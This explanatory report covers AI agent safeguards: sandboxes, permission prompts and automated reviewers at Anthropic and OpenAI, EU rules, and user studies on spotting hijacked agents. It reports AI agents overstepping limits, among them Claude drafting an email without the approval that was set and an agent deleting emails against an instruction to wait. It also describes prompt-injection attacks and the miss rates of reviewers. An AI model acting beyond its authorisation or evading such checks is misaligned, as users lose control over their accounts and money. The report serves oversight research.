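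Victims have got more of their money back. The share of losses refunded rose from 54% to 65%, and the Payment Systems Regulator says firms now refund 97% of claims the scheme covers. According to Take Five, an anti-fraud campaign, firms returned 65% of all scam losses in the first half of 2026, including those outside the scheme, up from 62% a year earlier.

### Do refunds make customers careless?

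The main objection to the scheme is moral hazard, the tendency to take more risks when someone else bears the cost. Peltzman's argument about car safety has the same form. In its 2024 assessment of its proposal, the regulator counted moral hazard among the costs that a lower refund limit would reduce (Payment Systems Regulator, 2024). The regulator originally planned a limit of £415,000 but cut it after banks objected, according to Which?'s *How scam refund rules are reducing fraud*.

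The regulator now says there is no evidence of "reckless consumer behaviour". Firms reject only about 3% of claims by value because the customer was not careful enough, and 0.5% because the customer invented the scam. These low rates are weaker evidence than they look, because firms told Frontier Economics that the carelessness exception is hard to use even when they believe it applies, and a few suspect that false claims have risen but cannot prove it.

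Only 24% of consumers in a January 2025 survey knew that the scheme existed, which is a simpler reason to doubt that the objection has been tested yet. People cannot grow careless because of a guarantee they have never heard of, but carelessness could increase as more people learn about it.

People also have a reason to stay careful because a refund does not undo all the harm. In a survey of more than 1,500 British adults reported by FF News, almost one in five fraud victims said the experience had left them anxious or depressed, and half said they trusted other people less. This reason to stay careful is weakest for small purchase scams, now the most common kind, because most of the harm is the lost money.

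Regulation Tomorrow (2026) reported that the regulator planned to open a consultation in December 2026 on applying the scheme more consistently. The scheme assumes that a criminal deceived a person into paying. When an AI agent pays, the criminal may have deceived only the software, and payment rules for agents have to address that case.

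## What AI agents do by default before a sensitive action

Before an AI agent spends money, the software around it can block the payment, ask the user, pass the request to an automated reviewer or let it go ahead. Products differ on this, even within one company. Anthropic's browser agent, Claude in Chrome, does not make purchases. Claude Cowork, the company's agent for office work, can make them after an automated reviewer checks the request. OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, would need network access to make a purchase, and it asks the user before connecting.

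The table shows how four agents treat sensitive actions under their standard settings for individual customers. The entries come from Anthropic's *Claude in Chrome permissions guide*, Anthropic's *Get started with Claude Cowork*, the Claude Code manual and OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security*. The Cowork column applies when the user's connectors (links to services such as a mail account) are set to "Needs approval".

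| Action | Claude in Chrome (August 2026) | Claude Cowork (November 2026) | Claude Code (November 2026) | Codex (May 2026) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Purchases | Blocked | Automated review | Automated review | User confirms |
| Sending messages | Automated review | Automated review | Automated review | User confirms |
| Entering passwords | User confirms | User confirms, in a browser | Allowed for the service they belong to, blocked elsewhere | User confirms any use over the network |
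| Permanent deletion | Blocked | User confirms for files; automated review or a prompt for connectors | Blocked for files older than the session, unless the user names them | Allowed in the project folder; user confirms elsewhere |
| Sharing private data | User confirms; card and ID data blocked | Automated review | Mostly blocked | User confirms any use of the network |

An agent's default can depend as much on the tool it uses as on the action. Suppose a user asks Claude to permanently delete 200 old emails. Deletion is prohibited if Claude works through the browser, but if it uses a mail connector in Cowork, the request goes to the automated reviewer or to the user. Someone who has seen the browser agent refuse could reasonably expect Cowork to refuse too.

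Anthropic does not explain in the guide how it enforces the browser agent's prohibitions, so it is also unclear how firm they are. They apply in every mode, including "Skip all approvals", in which nothing checks the agent's actions automatically, so they presumably depend on how Anthropic trained the model. That would make them weaker than a hard limit in the surrounding software.

### Sandboxes

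In Codex, the operating system enforces the sandbox's limits, so they apply whatever the model writes. By default, a command can read files and change those in the current project folder, but it can't use the network. Some things in the folder are read-only, including the project's stored history and Codex's own settings. *Inside the Codex sandbox* (Bolin, 2026) describes the same basic arrangement in November, with file and network limits that the user controls.

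A sandbox reduces permission prompts because commands run inside it can do little harm. Anthropic reported in October 2025 that sandboxing cut permission prompts in Claude Code by 84% in its internal use. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar pattern in the work of OpenAI's own staff. In an illustrative set of 10,000 actions, 9,280 stayed inside the sandbox and 720 needed permission to leave it. Sandboxes probably suit engineers working on well-organised code better than they suit most people, so an ordinary user might see a smaller reduction.

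When Codex runs on OpenAI's servers instead of the user's computer, setup programs run first, with access to the network and any passwords they need. Before the agent starts, OpenAI's software removes the passwords and, unless the user has chosen otherwise, turns off the network. A hidden instruction could still mislead the agent, but the agent would not have those passwords and, with the network off, would have no connection to send data over.

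The protection is weaker for agents that do office work. Cowork also runs its code in an isolated environment on Anthropic's servers, but according to Anthropic's *Use Claude Cowork safely*, the isolation does not limit what the agent can read or do through the accounts a user has connected. A sandbox would not have protected Summer Yue's emails if the agent could still delete them. Cowork can also operate the user's own screen by clicking and typing. It asks before using each application, but there is no sandbox between the agent and whatever is open there.

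Open-source agents leave more of this work to the user. In *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems*, Pirch, Horlboge and colleagues (2026) examined OpenClaw and three similar programs. Several protections failed even against attackers with modest abilities, and running the agents securely took detailed knowledge and careful configuration. In all four, the code that controls access to files ran with the same privileges as the code that processes incoming messages, so an attacker who took over the message-processing code could bypass the file controls.

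### Blocked sites and standing permissions

A browser agent can also treat some websites as off limits. Anthropic blocked whole categories of site, including financial services, adult content and pirated material, when it began testing its browser agent in August 2025. Employers can also list sites the agent must avoid, or the only sites it may visit. On some other sites, Claude in Chrome asks the user before every action. Blocking by category requires nothing of the user and no judgement about individual requests, but it also stops harmless tasks, such as checking a bank balance.

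Where the software does ask, the user can usually approve a single action or give standing permission for all later actions of that kind. Standing permission reduces the number of prompts, but it also covers requests the user has not yet seen. Claude in Chrome limits this risk by asking again before it downloads a file, enters sensitive information or grants an authorisation, even on a site the user has permanently approved.

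Standing permissions can also bypass the automated reviewer. In Cowork's Auto mode, a connector tool set to "Always allow" runs without a prompt or an automated check, unless the connector marks that tool as destructive. A tool set to "Needs approval" still gets the check. A user who clicked "Always allow" months ago to avoid prompts may therefore have less protection under the new default than someone who never did. Claude Code instead suspends rules broad enough to let the agent run any code while auto mode is on, because they would let commands bypass the reviewer.

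Anthropic has begun to offer an "Always ask" setting for individual connector tools, such as one that sends email. With this setting, the agent is meant to ask the user before using the tool in every mode, and the user's answer replaces the automated check. The setting covers only the chosen tool, and Anthropic warns that the agent may be able to get the same information through a different one.

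### Payment limits

An agent can buy something without the user's full card details. The user can instead give it an authorisation limited by amount, shop or expiry date. Google's Agent Payments Protocol, announced in September 2025, is one example. For purchases made while the user is away, the user signs a digital "mandate" beforehand with conditions such as a price limit, and the payment system can check the purchase against them.

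Suppose a user authorises an agent to spend up to £60 on running shoes at one shop. An attacker who takes over the agent can waste the £60, but cannot empty the account or send the money elsewhere. These limits hold even if the agent, the automated reviewer and the user all fail to notice the attack. They do not ensure the shoes are the right size, and they protect the user less if the user authorises large sums to avoid being asked again. A signed mandate also records what the user agreed to, which would help settle a dispute over whether the agent exceeded it.

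Unlike Britain's refund rule for bank-transfer scams, Anthropic's guidance for Cowork leaves users responsible for everything the agent does on their behalf, including purchases, messages and scheduled tasks that run while nobody is watching. Anthropic advises users not to schedule purchases or messages, and to approve each action by hand when a mistake would be hard to undo.

### How automated review became the default at Anthropic

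Until 2026, Claude Code's standard setting asked the user to approve every file change and command. On 24 March, Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* (2026) introduced a mode in which an automated reviewer makes these decisions instead. It was first available as a preview for customers on the Team plan and became available to all users on 10 July.

On 14 August, Anthropic made auto mode the default for new sessions on its individual and Team plans. The company's main reason was that the reviewer had caught more dangerous commands than people did in tests, a claim that a later section examines. Large organisations, and customers who use Claude through other companies' cloud services, initially had to turn it on themselves. By late November, recent versions of Claude Code started interactive sessions in auto mode on every plan, except for organisations set up to handle protected American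 health data, which still started in manual mode.

On 22 October, Anthropic announced that auto mode would become the default in most Claude apps from the following week, again starting with individual and Team customers. This change affected many more kinds of work, because the reviewer now judged requests to send messages or change documents as well as commands written by programmers. According to Anthropic, Enterprise customers still started in manual mode in late November, except in Cowork's panel in Chrome. Their administrators can remove auto mode.

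Anthropic's rollout of the change fits the research on why defaults stick. Users who had never chosen a setting received a notice and moved to auto mode. Users who had chosen another setting kept it, and some were asked once whether they wanted to switch. Anyone can change back with a keystroke in Claude Code or a menu in the other apps. As a result, most people who do nothing now get an automated reviewer instead of prompts.

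In auto mode, reading files and making edits inside the project folder mostly go ahead without review. The reviewer examines most other actions, and a long list of them is blocked unless the user has clearly asked for them. The list includes:

- discarding work that the user has not yet saved to the project's history
- deleting files in bulk from cloud storage
- publishing content to a project that belongs to someone else
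- merging a change to the code that no human has approved
- running a command with an option that turns off a safety check

A user can lift a block only by giving specific permission. In Anthropic's example, telling the agent "you can force-push" (overwrite the shared copy of a project) isn't enough, because the user has to name the branch. The permission covers one action unless the user says it is ongoing. If the reviewer returns no verdict, the action does not run. These rules follow Saltzer and Schroeder's principle of fail-safe defaults.

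Instructions not to act are less secure. If a user writes "don't push" or "wait until I review", the reviewer treats the remark as a reason to block matching actions. But it reads the remark from the conversation each time, so the block is lost if compaction removes the instruction, as happened to Yue's instruction to wait. Anthropic warns of this in the manual and recommends a written "deny rule" for anyone who wants a guarantee. A deny rule is kept outside the conversation and applies in every mode, including the one that turns off nearly all other checks. But the user has to know the difference, and telling the agent to wait is much more natural.

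### OpenAI's comparable setting

OpenAI released a similar reviewer for Codex, called Auto-review, in April 2026, but users had to turn it on. Under the standard settings described in May, Codex works in a sandbox and the user decides whether an action may go beyond it. With Auto-review on, a second agent makes most of those decisions.

Trębacz and colleagues argue that the older arrangement weakened security because people worked around it. Some switched to Full Access, which removes the sandbox. Others wrote rules that allowed every command beginning with "python", even though such a command can do almost anything. Adams and Sasse found a similar vicious circle with passwords.

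In the illustrative set of 10,000 actions, all 720 requests to leave the sandbox would have interrupted a user who approved them by hand. Auto-review approved 713 and refused 7. After 4 of the refusals, the agent found another way to continue, so only 3 requests reached a person. That is 240 times fewer interruptions, in line with the company's overall estimate of about 200. The number of interruptions alone does not show whether the 713 approvals were right.

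Codex and Claude Code have different gaps. Codex's reviewer examines only requests to leave the sandbox, so it cannot stop an agent from ruining files inside the project folder. Claude Code's reviewer also examines most commands that affect only that folder. But Claude Code's sandbox and reviewer are separate settings that users can combine, and a user who relies on the reviewer alone has no sandbox to limit the damage when the reviewer makes a mistake.

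OpenAI has since made its reviewer easier to use by adding an option in August that hands approvals to it without any change to the settings file (Vaughan, 2026, *Codex CLI v0.147.0*). OpenAI's own staff already use a stricter setup, in which the reviewer is on, Codex must stay in a sandbox, and unfamiliar websites need approval. According to OpenAI's *How we build safety, security, and privacy into dots* (2026), the company's newer always-on consumer agents, called dots, have a separate check before they act, and users can write custom rules for them.

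### Prompts or a reviewer the user cannot see

Researchers have criticised this choice of safeguards. In *How Agents Ask for Permission*, Michael and Roesner (2026) reviewed 21 proposed systems that let individual users set an agent's permissions. They then tried five commercial agents in May and June 2026: the Claude chatbot, Cowork, Codex, ChatGPT's chat mode and ChatGPT's agent mode, which controls a browser on OpenAI's servers.

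Individual permissions matter because people want different things. Michael and Roesner give the example of a company rule that lets an agent send passport details only to recognised airlines. The rule would frustrate someone who books through a small travel agency, and it would not satisfy someone who never wants to share those details.

The 21 proposals had three main goals: to require little effort from users, to state permissions in a precise formal language, and to enforce them with ordinary software that gives the same answer every time. Twelve reduced the user's effort and eleven used formal rules, but none fully achieved all three goals. Only six clearly let users change or withdraw a permission later, which is a serious omission if people's needs change.

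The commercial agents mostly let users change permissions, but Michael and Roesner found that they pushed people towards one of two extremes. Either the agent asked for approval constantly, or a language model decided and the user had little insight or control. ChatGPT's chat mode asked for approval of every action covered by a permission, with no way to approve one in advance. Its agent mode had no comparable permissions and could use Gmail in its remote browser without the approval that chat mode required. Codex's reviewer was optional, but users could not turn it on for only some tools.

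In their most telling example, the Claude chatbot created an email draft without asking, although the tool was set to "Needs approval". The request it sent carried a tag marking approval as unnecessary. When asked why, Claude said it had inferred permission from the researchers' request. This is weak evidence, since a model can give a plausible but wrong explanation of its behaviour, but the tag shows that the software had not required approval.

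By November, Anthropic's documentation stated that a tool on "Needs approval" can run without asking the user in Auto mode, though the label still suggests the opposite. The "Always ask" setting gives users the kind of control over individual tools that Michael and Roesner found missing, but only once it reaches their account and they know to look for it.

The criticism that reviewers are opaque is only partly true of coding agents. OpenAI publishes its reviewer's default policy, and Claude Code can print its full list of rules. Users still cannot easily predict how the model will apply a rule to a particular action. After a refusal, Claude Code usually names the rule but does not give a written explanation. Michael and Roesner tested the products from the outside at one point in time, and some have changed since.

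In a broader survey, *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem*, Wang, Li and Tian (2026) argue that people should remain central. They examined 59 papers, 21 agent products and 26 security add-ons as of April 2026. Of the products, 16 let users set boundaries such as permitted folders, 15 asked for approval while the agent worked, and 14 let users write rules. None used "intent anchoring", in which software checks each action against the user's original request, although five papers proposed it.

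Wang and colleagues take this as evidence that companies had learned from experience that human participation is more reliable. That inference was doubtful even then, because asking for approval is also easy to build and lets a company say that the user agreed. Anthropic had already released a preview of auto mode, in which a reviewer checks for actions that go beyond the user's request. Auto mode became the default in August, which further weakens the argument from industry practice.

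Wang and colleagues' other arguments would apply whatever products companies sold. Requests are often too vague to show what the user would accept, and a reviewer cannot supply information the user never gave. An attacker who can fool the agent's model may also be able to fool the model that reviews it. A rule such as "read only files in this folder" avoids both problems because software can check it exactly. But writing rules takes skill, and permissions tend to widen as users click "always allow" and never revisit the choice. Wang and colleagues conclude that none of the five approaches they studied gives strong protection with little effort. They propose using automated checks for the clear cases and asking people about the rest.

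### What European law requires

Article 14 of the EU's 2024 AI Act requires the makers of high-risk AI systems to design them for effective human oversight. The people overseeing a system must be able to understand its limits, disregard its output, and intervene or stop it safely. They must also be able to remain aware of automation bias, but this is a modest safeguard because Parasuraman and Manzey found that training and instructions do not prevent the bias.

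The article does not require a person to approve each action, and it covers few personal agents because it applies only to high-risk uses, such as choosing job applicants and deciding who gets credit. An agent that tidies an inbox or buys shoes would normally not be covered, even though it can do its user considerable harm. The Act originally set these duties to begin on 2 August 2026 for most high-risk uses. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them, to December 2027 at the latest for those uses and August 2028 for AI built into products such as machinery.

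The Cyber Resilience Act, which requires secure default settings, is more directly relevant to personal agents. Its duty to report actively exploited weaknesses began on 11 September 2026, and its main requirements apply from 11 December 2027. The Act should cover an agent that a company sells as a program for the user's computer. It may not cover a service that runs entirely on the company's website, or free open-source software that nobody supplies commercially.

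The Cyber Resilience Act does not specify what a secure configuration is for an agent. A sandbox without network access would be easy to defend as secure. It is harder to say whether asking the user to approve every command is more secure than using an automated reviewer.

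## Experiments on whether people notice an agent going wrong

A confirmation prompt or a stop button protects users only if they can tell that something is wrong. Summer Yue could tell at once, but many failures are harder to see. An agent may base a plausible report on planted information, or pick a product from a misleading page, and the user sees only the finished work. Since 2025, several groups of researchers have tested how often people notice such failures.

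### An agent turned against its user

*Are You Sure?* (Li, Dai and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest of these experiments, with 303 people. The experiment studied attacks that corrupt the material an agent relies on so that the agent misleads its user. The false information comes from an assistant the user has chosen to trust, not from a stranger, as in a phishing email.

Each participant spent about 40 minutes doing three of nine tasks with a working agent in a simulated office. In one task, the participant played a recruiter and asked the agent to pick the best candidate from a set of CVs, one of which contained hidden text that inflated the applicant's qualifications. Other tasks included preparing a medical report, comparing travel prices and answering email. Every task contained an attack, and participants did not know what the study was testing. Afterwards they said whether they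 had noticed anything unusual in the agent's output. Li and colleagues counted both "yes" and "unsure" as noticing.

Each participant saw one of three kinds of warning. The static disclaimer appeared once, at the start. The persistent reminder was an icon and a short warning beside every reply. The interrupting alert appeared when the agent produced suspicious output and stopped the work until the participant acknowledged the alert.

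| Warning | Tasks in which people noticed something | Professionals | General users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Static disclaimer | 47 of 549 (8.6%) | 6.8% | 9.6% |
| Persistent reminder | 36 of 180 (20.0%) | 18.4% | 21.5% |
| Interrupting alert | 45 of 180 (25.0%) | 22.2% | 26.5% |

The paper describes these percentages as shares of participants, but they match its group sizes only as shares of tasks, with three tasks per person. It reports that 85 people (28%) noticed at least one attack. Its text also describes three groups of about 100 people, while its tables list groups of 183, 60 and 60, and it does not explain the difference.

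Participants could notice "something unusual" without knowing what was wrong. They correctly explained the problem in only 2.7% of cases with the static disclaimer and 17.2% with the alert. Because every task included an attack, the study can't show how often people would have been suspicious without one. A warning that only made everyone more suspicious would therefore look like a success, though the rise in correct explanations suggests that the alert did more than that.

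The professionals, who had advanced computing or programming skills, did no better than general users with any of the warnings. Li and colleagues call this the "expert's paradox" and suggest that experts judge the quality of an agent's output but trust the way it works. In the task where the agent recommended a malicious software package, none of the professionals noticed, compared with 8.1% of general users. But the gaps in the table are only three or four points, the paper reports no statistical test of them, and a rough calculation suggests they could easily be due to chance. The study is good evidence that expertise did not help, but only weak evidence that it made people worse at noticing.

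### The case for interruption and cheap checking

One lesson Li and colleagues draw for the design of warnings is that they should interrupt. Only 24% of the people who got the static disclaimer remembered seeing it, and one said, "I was more focused on solving problems." A warning that appeared during the work more than doubled the share of attacks people noticed. But the quiet reminder and the interrupting alert differed by only 9 tasks out of 180, which could be chance. The experiment therefore supports warning people during the work more strongly than it supports interrupting them, although the browser experiments described earlier favoured interruption too.

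The second lesson is that checking must be easy. With the alert, people noticed the attack on a cover letter 40% of the time, up from 6.3% with the disclaimer. For a web search, the figure rose from 9.8% to 50%. It rose much less for comparing travel prices (7.9% to 15%) and answering email (9.3% to 15%). Li and colleagues explain that a participant can spot an odd word in a letter at a glance, but checking an itinerary or an email takes effort. In the email task, the hijacked agent also deleted the messages that would have shown what it had done.

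This explanation is plausible, but Li and colleagues proposed it after seeing the results and did not measure how long checking took. If the 60 people in the alert group were spread evenly, about 20 did each task, so 15% would be three people.

People who missed the attack despite a reminder or an alert often said that they trusted AI systems more afterwards. An IT professional who had missed it said the alert "improved my overall sense of safety". Some employees in the 15-month phishing trial reacted the same way to the training page. Users found the experiment with the alert pleasant, which Li and colleagues take as a sign that people value being interrupted. But people who missed the attack rated the experiment as more pleasant (4.59 out of 5) than people who noticed the attack did (3.96).

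### Supervising an agent on manipulative websites

An agent can also go wrong on a website that no attacker has tampered with. Many sites use "dark patterns", designs that steer people into choices they would not otherwise make, such as a pre-ticked consent box. Tang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents*, built 16 imitation shopping, social media and video sites with one such design in each. Each of the 22 participants did eight tasks alone and watched recordings of Operator, an OpenAI agent that clicks and types in a browser, doing the other eight. They could pause a recording, let it run to approve what the agent was doing, or skip it to object.

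Supervision appeared to help. Averaged across the 16 designs, people avoided the manipulation 72% of the time on their own and 85% of the time when supervising the agent. The supervised agent did better than people alone on ten designs, the same on four and worse on two. The largest gain was on pre-selected settings, where avoidance rose from 33% to 80%.

Much of that gain probably came from the agent rather than the supervisor. When Tang and colleagues had earlier tested Operator without a supervisor, it avoided 11 of the 16 manipulations and stopped to ask the user about the other five. On those 11, supervisors mostly only needed to let it continue, and they avoided the manipulation 98% of the time, compared with 90% for people working alone. On the five where the agent had asked for a decision, supervisors avoided the manipulation only 54% of the time, compared with 33% for people working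 alone. On a site that made registration look compulsory, supervisors did worse than people working alone, at 25% against 40%.

Some supervisors succeeded without recognising the trick. They ended a task when the agent did something unexpected, such as accepting terms without scrolling through them. They resembled the shoppers who never understood their browser's phishing warning but gave up on the site anyway.

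Supervising the agent narrowed participants' view of the page. Several looked only at the product the agent had chosen and overlooked misleading claims about the others. One said of the alternatives, "I did not even see other ones." Eight described switching between the agent's written plan and the live screen, and thirteen had to guess why it had made its choices. Participants reported no awareness of manipulation in 66% of supervised tasks and 59% of tasks they did alone, a difference small enough to be due to chance.

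Only about 11 people did each task in each condition, so one person's choice changes a rate by about nine percentage points. Participants also answered questions about manipulative design after every task, which gave them a reason to look for it in the next one. Even so, people supervising an agent cannot be expected to catch what they would miss when working without one. In *The Obvious Invisible Threat* (2025), 38 of 39 people working without an agent consented to malicious privacy policies.

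### When the agent shows its work

An obvious remedy is to show the user more of what the agent did and why. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies of this approach, each with 12 employees of a large technology firm. The studies used Magentic-UI, a research system whose agent browses the web and records its steps with screenshots.

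The first study tested the ordinary display, a long list of steps. One task was to work out how much a family would save by buying annual passes to an aquarium. Ten of the 12 completed attempts ended with a wrong answer. In six, the agent could not find the price of a child's ticket and estimated it. Three participants noticed the estimate, but none of them reached the right answer. Participants complained that the record was too long and repetitive to review.

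In the second study, the researchers replaced the list with three kinds of summary. People caught 39% of wrong answers with a flowchart of the agent's steps, 52% with a short text that cited its sources, and 65% with a checklist of the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. Each summary came with different questions, so these rates are only roughly comparable. The more useful result is that people who accepted wrong answers often said the agent's process looked reasonable. A reasonable plan can still fail because of one wrong step, and a flowchart shows the plan more clearly than it shows that step.

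The third study compared the ordinary list with a new display built around the checklist. Half of the answers that participants checked were wrong. The counts below follow from the averages in the paper.

| | Ordinary list of steps | New display |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers caught | 13 of 24 | 13 of 24 |
| Right answers rejected | 2 of 24 | 0 of 24 |
| Average time to catch a wrong answer | 271 seconds | 230 seconds |
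| Confidence when accepting a wrong answer (1 to 7) | 3.6 | 4.8 |

Overall accuracy rose from 72.9% to 77.1%, but only because people no longer rejected two correct answers. The miss rate stayed at 46%. People found errors faster, but they were more confident about the errors they missed. The checklist may be partly responsible for this confidence, because it showed a green tick whenever the agent had recorded a requirement as met, even if the record was wrong. With 12 participants, all of these differences are uncertain, and the true effect on confidence could be close to zero.

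Larger experiments on AI answers, rather than actions, have found a similar problem with explanations. Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026), in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, gave 125 people science and mathematics problems that were too hard for most of them, along with an AI's answers, half of which were wrong. Participants earned a bonus for each correct judgement. Those who saw only the answer accepted about 61% of the right answers and 53% of the wrong ones. An explanation arguing that the answer was correct raised these figures to 75% and 58%. When the explanation argued both for and against the answer, people accepted 68% of the right answers and 47% of the wrong ones. This was the only format that clearly made them better at rejecting wrong answers, but each group had only 25 people, so the differences are again uncertain.

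In *Revealing AI Reasoning Increases Trust but Crowds Out Unique Human Knowledge* (2025), participants knew that the AI lacked a crucial piece of information, but showing them its reasoning still raised their agreement with it from 77.3% to 81.7%. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) describes an experiment in which explanations also made people more confident but not more accurate.

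A confirmation prompt that includes the agent's reasons for an action could therefore make the action easier to approve without helping users judge it better. The results of Palod and colleagues suggest also including the best reason to refuse, although none of these studies tested that on an agent's actions.

### Silent and visible failures

*Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) gives the clearest account of how checking fails. In its experiment, 36 people who could program in Python each completed six short tasks with a coding agent. The agent's code was correct in two tasks. In two others, it contained an error that made the automatic checks fail, with a comment pointing to the problem. In the remaining two, it contained a silent error that the checks did not catch. The instructions explained that the checks covered only basic functions.

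Participants fixed 28 of the 71 silent errors with a result (39%). In 34 of the 43 tasks where they missed the error, they rated their confidence in the solution 4 or 5 out of 5.

In 65 of the 71 tasks, participants did some checking beyond what the study required, but it was often the wrong kind to find the agent's error. In one task, the agent had to add up a customer's charges, and its code ignored refunds. Running the supplied example again would not reveal the error, but testing a charge with an equal refund would, because the total should be zero. Participants produced evidence that could have exposed the error in 35 tasks, recognised what it meant in 30 and fixed the error in 26. They fixed two more in other ways. As in Cranor's scheme, people who paid attention could still fail at a later step.

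Participants wore glasses that tracked their gaze and a watch that measured heart rate and breathing. These signals did not reliably show when a person had stopped checking properly, so software could not use them to ask for more care at that moment. Gaze patterns that seemed to separate success from failure mostly disappeared or reversed when the researchers compared each person with themselves, and the watch data showed no reliable difference. People who fixed the error spent about 10.8 minutes on the task, against 5.8 for those who missed it, and went without typing for more of that time. Some of the extra time must have gone on fixing the error, but the pauses suggest that people were reading or thinking, so counting clicks and keystrokes would be a poor way to measure supervision.

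Programming skill helped in this experiment. Beginners fixed 17% of silent errors, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced ones 57%, though only six beginners and seven advanced programmers took part. Experience with AI agents made no measurable difference. The contrast with Li and colleagues' professionals may arise because the problem was in a different place. A good programmer can find an error in code by reading it, but programming skill does not help them notice that someone has tampered with the documents an agent consulted.

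A visible failure seemed to make people more careful, but only briefly. Participants fixed 12 of 24 silent errors that came right after a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when one correct task came in between. Only six people were in the second situation, so the researchers treat the result as suggestive. The result fits the older research on complacency towards reliable machines.

### Practice with simulated attacks

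Li and colleagues argue that users should learn from experience in a "security flight simulator", where an agent misleads them without causing real harm. They reason that a general instruction to be careful does little for someone who sees the agent as a colleague, while being fooled makes the danger concrete. Participants who began with vague worries about privacy ended with specific ones, such as data leaking from one tool to another.

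The main evidence is that more than 90% of the people who noticed an attack, with either the reminder or the alert, said they would be more cautious in future. This measures stated intentions, not later behavior. It also leaves out the people who noticed nothing, who had the most to learn. The paper's example questionnaire told participants about the manipulation, and a final survey asked about their future caution, so "yes" was the natural answer.

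Before the tasks in the same experiment, participants said how often they double-checked an AI's output. The participants who said they did this often noticed 8.3% of attacks, and the rest noticed 8.2%.

Dissanayake and colleagues offer better evidence for practice, because they measured behaviour. After the first three tasks, participants learned which of their solutions had failed. The share of silent errors they fixed then rose from 28% to 51%. They did not check more often in the second round, but their tests were better targeted and they understood the results better. One participant had concluded that there "might be a trap in the questions". The study had no comparison group without this feedback, so some of the gain may have come from getting used to the tasks. The second round took place in the same session, so the study does not show whether the gain would last.

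Workplace phishing simulations, which also have people practice on simulated attacks, helped little at best, partly because most employees closed the lesson without reading it. A simulator for agents would have the same problem outside a study that pays people to finish it.

### Simulated tasks and real accounts

Short experiments make people seem better at noticing failures in some ways and worse in others. People seem better partly because failures are far more common in the experiments than in ordinary use. All of Li and colleagues' tasks contained an attack, all of Tang and colleagues' websites were manipulative, half of the answers in Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues' third study were wrong, and two-thirds of the tasks in the programming experiment began with faulty code. People miss a larger share of what they are looking for when it is rare, so someone whose agent fails once in a thousand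 actions would probably notice a smaller share of failures than these participants did.

But the participants also had little to lose. One programmer reported making less effort because the tasks "felt low stakes". Research on browser warnings found that people take more risks in a laboratory than with their own passwords. Participants also lacked the knowledge that helps real users notice an agent's mistakes. Yue knew which messages she wanted to keep, whereas someone playing a recruiter has no view of the candidates and must rely on the documents supplied.

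Experiments can avoid some of this artificiality. In *SusBench* (2025), researchers added manipulative designs to websites, and only four participants (13.8%) suspected that the study had added them. But *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026), a study of software developers, says that most experiments on human oversight still use artificial checking tasks, and that researchers know little about how people supervise AI systems at work.

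The 8.6% and 39% are therefore poor estimates of what happens in a real inbox or software project. Comparisons within one experiment are more trustworthy because the same distortions affect both sides. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues, for example, tested both displays under equally artificial conditions. But the sessions lasted about an hour or less, so even these comparisons can't show what happens after weeks of use, when approval fatigue should be at its worst. Li and colleagues ran their main study on GPT-4o, a 2024 model, and newer agents may fall for fewer attacks. Users would then face hijacked agents less often, but they would be no better at recognising them.

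The studies also differ in when people could notice errors. Li and colleagues asked people what they had noticed after the work was done. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues showed people finished answers in their second and third studies, and the programmers reviewed finished code. Tang and colleagues' participants could refuse a step, but only by skipping a recording. In Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues' first study, people worked with a live agent that needed their approval for irreversible actions, but the researchers scored the outcome of each task, not each approval. A user who notices an error in a report an hour later can still correct it, but has to notice a mistaken payment or permanent deletion before the action runs.

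## Tests of automated review as a default

An automated reviewer checks an action before it runs, when a mistaken payment or deletion can still be prevented. Claude Code's reviewer is a good example because Anthropic has published its design and error rates, and outsiders have tested it.

### How the reviewer decides

Claude Code handles each action in a fixed order, which Anthropic described in March 2026:

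1. Actions that can't change anything, such as reading a file or searching text, go ahead. So do commands that the user has approved in advance with a narrow rule.
2. Edits to files inside the project folder also go ahead, because the user can inspect and undo them through version control, the software that keeps a project's history.
3. Everything else, including most commands and web requests, goes to a fast filter. The filter is a language model that answers only yes or no, with instructions to block when in doubt.
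4. If the filter objects, the same model gets the same material again, this time with instructions to reason before answering. Its second answer decides.

When the second check also objects, the agent receives the refusal and looks for a safer way to continue, so a false block usually leads to one retry. After repeated blocks, Claude Code goes back to asking the user, and automatic review resumes once the user approves the action it asks about. In March, Claude Code ended unattended runs at that point because there was no user to ask. According to Anthropic's November documentation, it now refuses the action and lets the agent keep working.

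The reviewer is instructed to judge what an action would do, whatever the command looks like. If the agent writes and runs a script, the reviewer assesses the script's contents. It treats anything the agent chose for itself as unauthorised until the user says otherwise, and it does not treat "can we fix this?" as permission.

The reviewer receives the user's messages and the agent's commands, but not the agent's explanations or the results of earlier steps. Anthropic removes the explanations because an agent could produce a persuasive excuse, such as that the user had already approved something similar. It removes the results because hostile instructions arrive in web pages and files, and text that never reaches the reviewer can't mislead it. (A separate check scans those results and warns the agent about suspicious content.)

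Anthropic also tested the alternatives, and including the explanations and results made the reviewer worse at judging overreach. Showing it only the commands produced the fewest misses, but it then blocked actions that users had plainly asked for. Under the chosen arrangement, if the agent cancels job "abc123" and the user never mentioned that job, the reviewer can't determine whether the agent found the name in a list or made it up.

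### The error rates Anthropic published

Anthropic tested the reviewer on 10,000 real actions from its staff's sessions, 52 real cases of overreach, and 1,000 synthetic attempts to leak data.

| | Harmless actions blocked | Overreach missed | Data leaks missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast filter alone | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

The slower check reviews only the actions that the filter has flagged. It can clear harmless actions but can't catch harmful ones that the filter let through, so adding it reduces false blocks and can only increase misses. Suppose 10 of 10,000 actions are overreach, a rate invented for illustration. The filter alone would stop about 9 of them and about 850 harmless actions, so about 1% of its blocks would be justified. The two stages together would stop about 8 of them and about 40 harmless actions, so about 17% of their blocks would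 be justified. With the slower check, the user would avoid some 800 needless interruptions or retries, and about one more case of overreach would get through.

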